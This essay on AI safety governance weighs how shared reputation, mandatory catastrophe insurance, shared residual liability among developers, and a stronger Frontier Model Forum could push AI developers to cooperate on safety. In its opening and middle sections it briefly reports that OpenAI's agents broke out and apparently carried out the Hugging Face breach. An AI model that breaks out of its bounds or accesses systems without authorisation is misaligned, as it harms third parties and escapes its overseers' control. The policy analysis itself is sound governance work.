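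Developers took some costly precautions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses are poor evidence that developers were protecting a shared reputation. OpenAI had to prevent its own agents from breaking out again, and Anthropic had also had breaches. A company that has had such incidents has good reason to stop and find the fault, even if nobody judges it by its competitors' failures. A pause by a developer with no incidents or safety concerns of its own would be better evidence.

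The joint statements fit Trout's argument better. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for developers to coordinate the pace of progress. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

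Concern for the industry's reputation is only one possible motive. Executives may sincerely fear a catastrophe, or hope voluntary promises will prevent stricter laws. A leading developer might also profit if coordination slowed competitors trying to catch up.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety: they trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, risk little if a rival breaks its word, and gain little by breaking their own. A shared reputation increases what companies lose if none cooperate, and outside evaluators could increase trust. But a developer could still gain a great deal by pressing ahead while its rivals slowed down.

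None of the incidents was a catastrophe. The reported harm was mainly unauthorised access to computer systems, whereas Trout is concerned with events such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. We can therefore infer little from the calm reaction about what would follow a disaster. Rival airlines gained after small crashes and lost after large ones. In the chemical industry, ordinary accidents cost rivals more in the five years after Bhopal than before it. Similarly, investors who barely react to a breach today might react very differently to a similar one after an AI disaster.

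### How AI compares with the earlier industries

Only a few companies lead frontier AI, so each has a large stake in the industry's reputation, which should limit free-riding. By comparison, dozens of American utilities founded INPO, the body that inspects their nuclear plants. But as AI spreads, more companies may become able to cause a disaster. That would increase the chance that at least one of them misjudges the risk and goes ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

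Blame was easy to assign after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI concluded within about a week that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Investigators might find it much harder to trace an attack by criminals using a model that anyone can download. They might also struggle to divide responsibility between a model's developer and a company that had retrained it. If nobody could establish whose model had failed, people would have more reason to distrust all models.

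The breach also resembled the weakness in airport screening before 2001. Many AI companies and researchers rely on Hugging Face, so an attacker who broke into it might be able to reach them too. A careful developer could suffer from a rival's lapse even if the public knew who was to blame.

INPO is backed by a regulator that licenses every reactor and can shut it down, and by an insurer that uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. The United States has no equivalent licence for frontier models, and Trout finds that insurers are reluctant to cover catastrophic AI risks. AI developers therefore face little of the pressure that eventually made careless nuclear operators change.

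Rivalry between countries weakens it further. A government that considers AI vital to its security may hesitate to stop its own developers while foreign ones continue. It may even rescue a developer after a disaster, and a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Trout observes that a rescue and a regulatory backlash are to some extent alternatives, so anyone who expects a severe backlash should worry less about a rescue.

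The greatest difference may be the size of the possible harm. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance of AI causing an extinction-level event. This estimate is a judgment, not a measured frequency. If an accident left no customers, courts or competitors, the developer responsible would face no reputational or legal consequences, and the industry could not learn from it as nuclear operators did from Three Mile Island. Developers would instead have to act on incidents such as those of 2026.

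### Requiring developers to insure themselves

Trout's preferred remedy is a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer could not exclude harms such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure.

He advises against a broader requirement with coverage limits of about $100 million, because insurers would cover many routine losses and work out the risk only after claims came in, which would be too late for a catastrophe. He would also bar developers from using "captives", insurance companies they own, because these don't provide the independent judgment that the law is meant to bring in.

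Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide so much cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects policies of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and too few insurers to be willing to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, like the one that American nuclear operators own. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to form a joint pool, which would cost more than a mutual.

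At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. But the premium would reflect only a small part of the harm from the largest disasters. Suppose new precautions reduced a developer's yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would fall by $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payments would fall by only

1% × $2 billion = $20 million

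Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the developer would not pay for precautions costing more than that unless it had other reasons to.

The insurer's power to refuse cover may therefore matter more than its prices. Trout points out that cyber insurers often require customers to add a second check when employees log in. An AI mutual could require particular tests or safeguards. It could also pay for safety research that all its members would use, which would reduce the problem of competitors copying one another's work. Because members elect a mutual's board, they would also have some influence over one another's conduct, which would partly address the unilateralist's curse.

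Schwarcz and Wolff, whose objection Trout discusses, argue from experience with insurance against hacking that insurers would struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout accepts that this would be difficult, but notes that a government agency would struggle too. Insurers could still charge more to companies with larger operations. That might discourage developers from deploying risky models too widely, but it would not reward a large developer for being careful.

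Insurers also have a mixed record with new catastrophes. In Trout's case studies, they priced risks fairly well when they knew what might go wrong, even if they were unsure of the odds. They did badly with events they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks. Trout suggests that the law could require insurers to search systematically for new threats.

Another worry is that private inspection would become an excuse not to build expertise in government. Trout replies that the two can support each other, and that private rules work better under the threat of public ones. His employer sells AI insurance and might gain from its wider use. But it did not fund the research, and the mutual he favours would belong to the developers.

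### Making rivals pay for a disaster

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, which would make AI developers pay directly for one another's catastrophes. A developer that caused a disaster would normally pay until it had nothing left, and the others would cover the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

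Suppose five developers are each worth $200 billion and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $600 billion of harm. The one at fault would lose its entire $200 billion, and if the others were equally risky, each would pay $100 billion. A developer's expected yearly losses would be

own disaster: 0.1% × $200 billion = $200 million

rivals' disasters: 4 × 0.1% × $100 billion = $400 million

Each would therefore gain more from making its four rivals safe than from making itself safe. Friedman hopes this would lead developers to inspect one another, share safety methods and perhaps set up a mutual of their own. Unlike splitting the whole bill equally, the arrangement preserves each developer's incentive to prevent its own accidents, because the one at fault still pays first.

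Friedman also considers making other developers pay before the developer at fault is bankrupt, for example if it is close to an important safety discovery. Because this would weaken that developer's incentive to be careful, he suggests treating the payments as loans that it would have to repay.

One weakness of the formula is that computing power and revenue measure a developer's size better than its care. A company could therefore lower its share by shrinking but might gain nothing from better testing. The scheme also fails if the harm exceeds what the whole industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, sixteen times the combined value of the five developers in the example.

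Trout doubts that billing developers after a disaster would be enough to make them cooperate beforehand, though the early nuclear payments he bases this on were too small to settle the question. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme also requires courts to be willing to hold developers liable. The scheme might make it harder to establish liability, because a company that would have to pay for a competitor's disaster has a reason to help the competitor defend itself and to keep damaging evidence out of court. Nuclear plant owners had a similar interest when they pressed for a settlement of the lawsuit over Three Mile Island.

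### A stronger Frontier Model Forum

The leading developers could cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Trout sees it as a possible beginning but thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO.

To come closer, it would need inspectors with access to unreleased models and a way to penalise members that ignored them. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that companies should not grade themselves. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the inspections if they applied the same tests at every company and reported serious problems to someone who could act on them. An insurer that covered only members in good standing would give companies a financial reason to comply.

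The forum could not control a developer that refused to join. By the logic of the unilateralist's curse, the company that stays outside and releases a dangerous model is likely to be the one that rates the danger lowest. A law could require leading developers in one country to join, but it would not apply to their foreign competitors.

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to delay new products can look like a cartel. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for cooperation on safety, and Trout thinks an insurance law could provide similar protection. The exemption would need limits, because AI developers could agree on a low standard that suited them all, much as Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler used their cooperation to avoid competing on cleaner exhausts. Lawmakers could allow developers to share test results and set minimum precautions while forbidding any agreement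 to do no more than the minimum.
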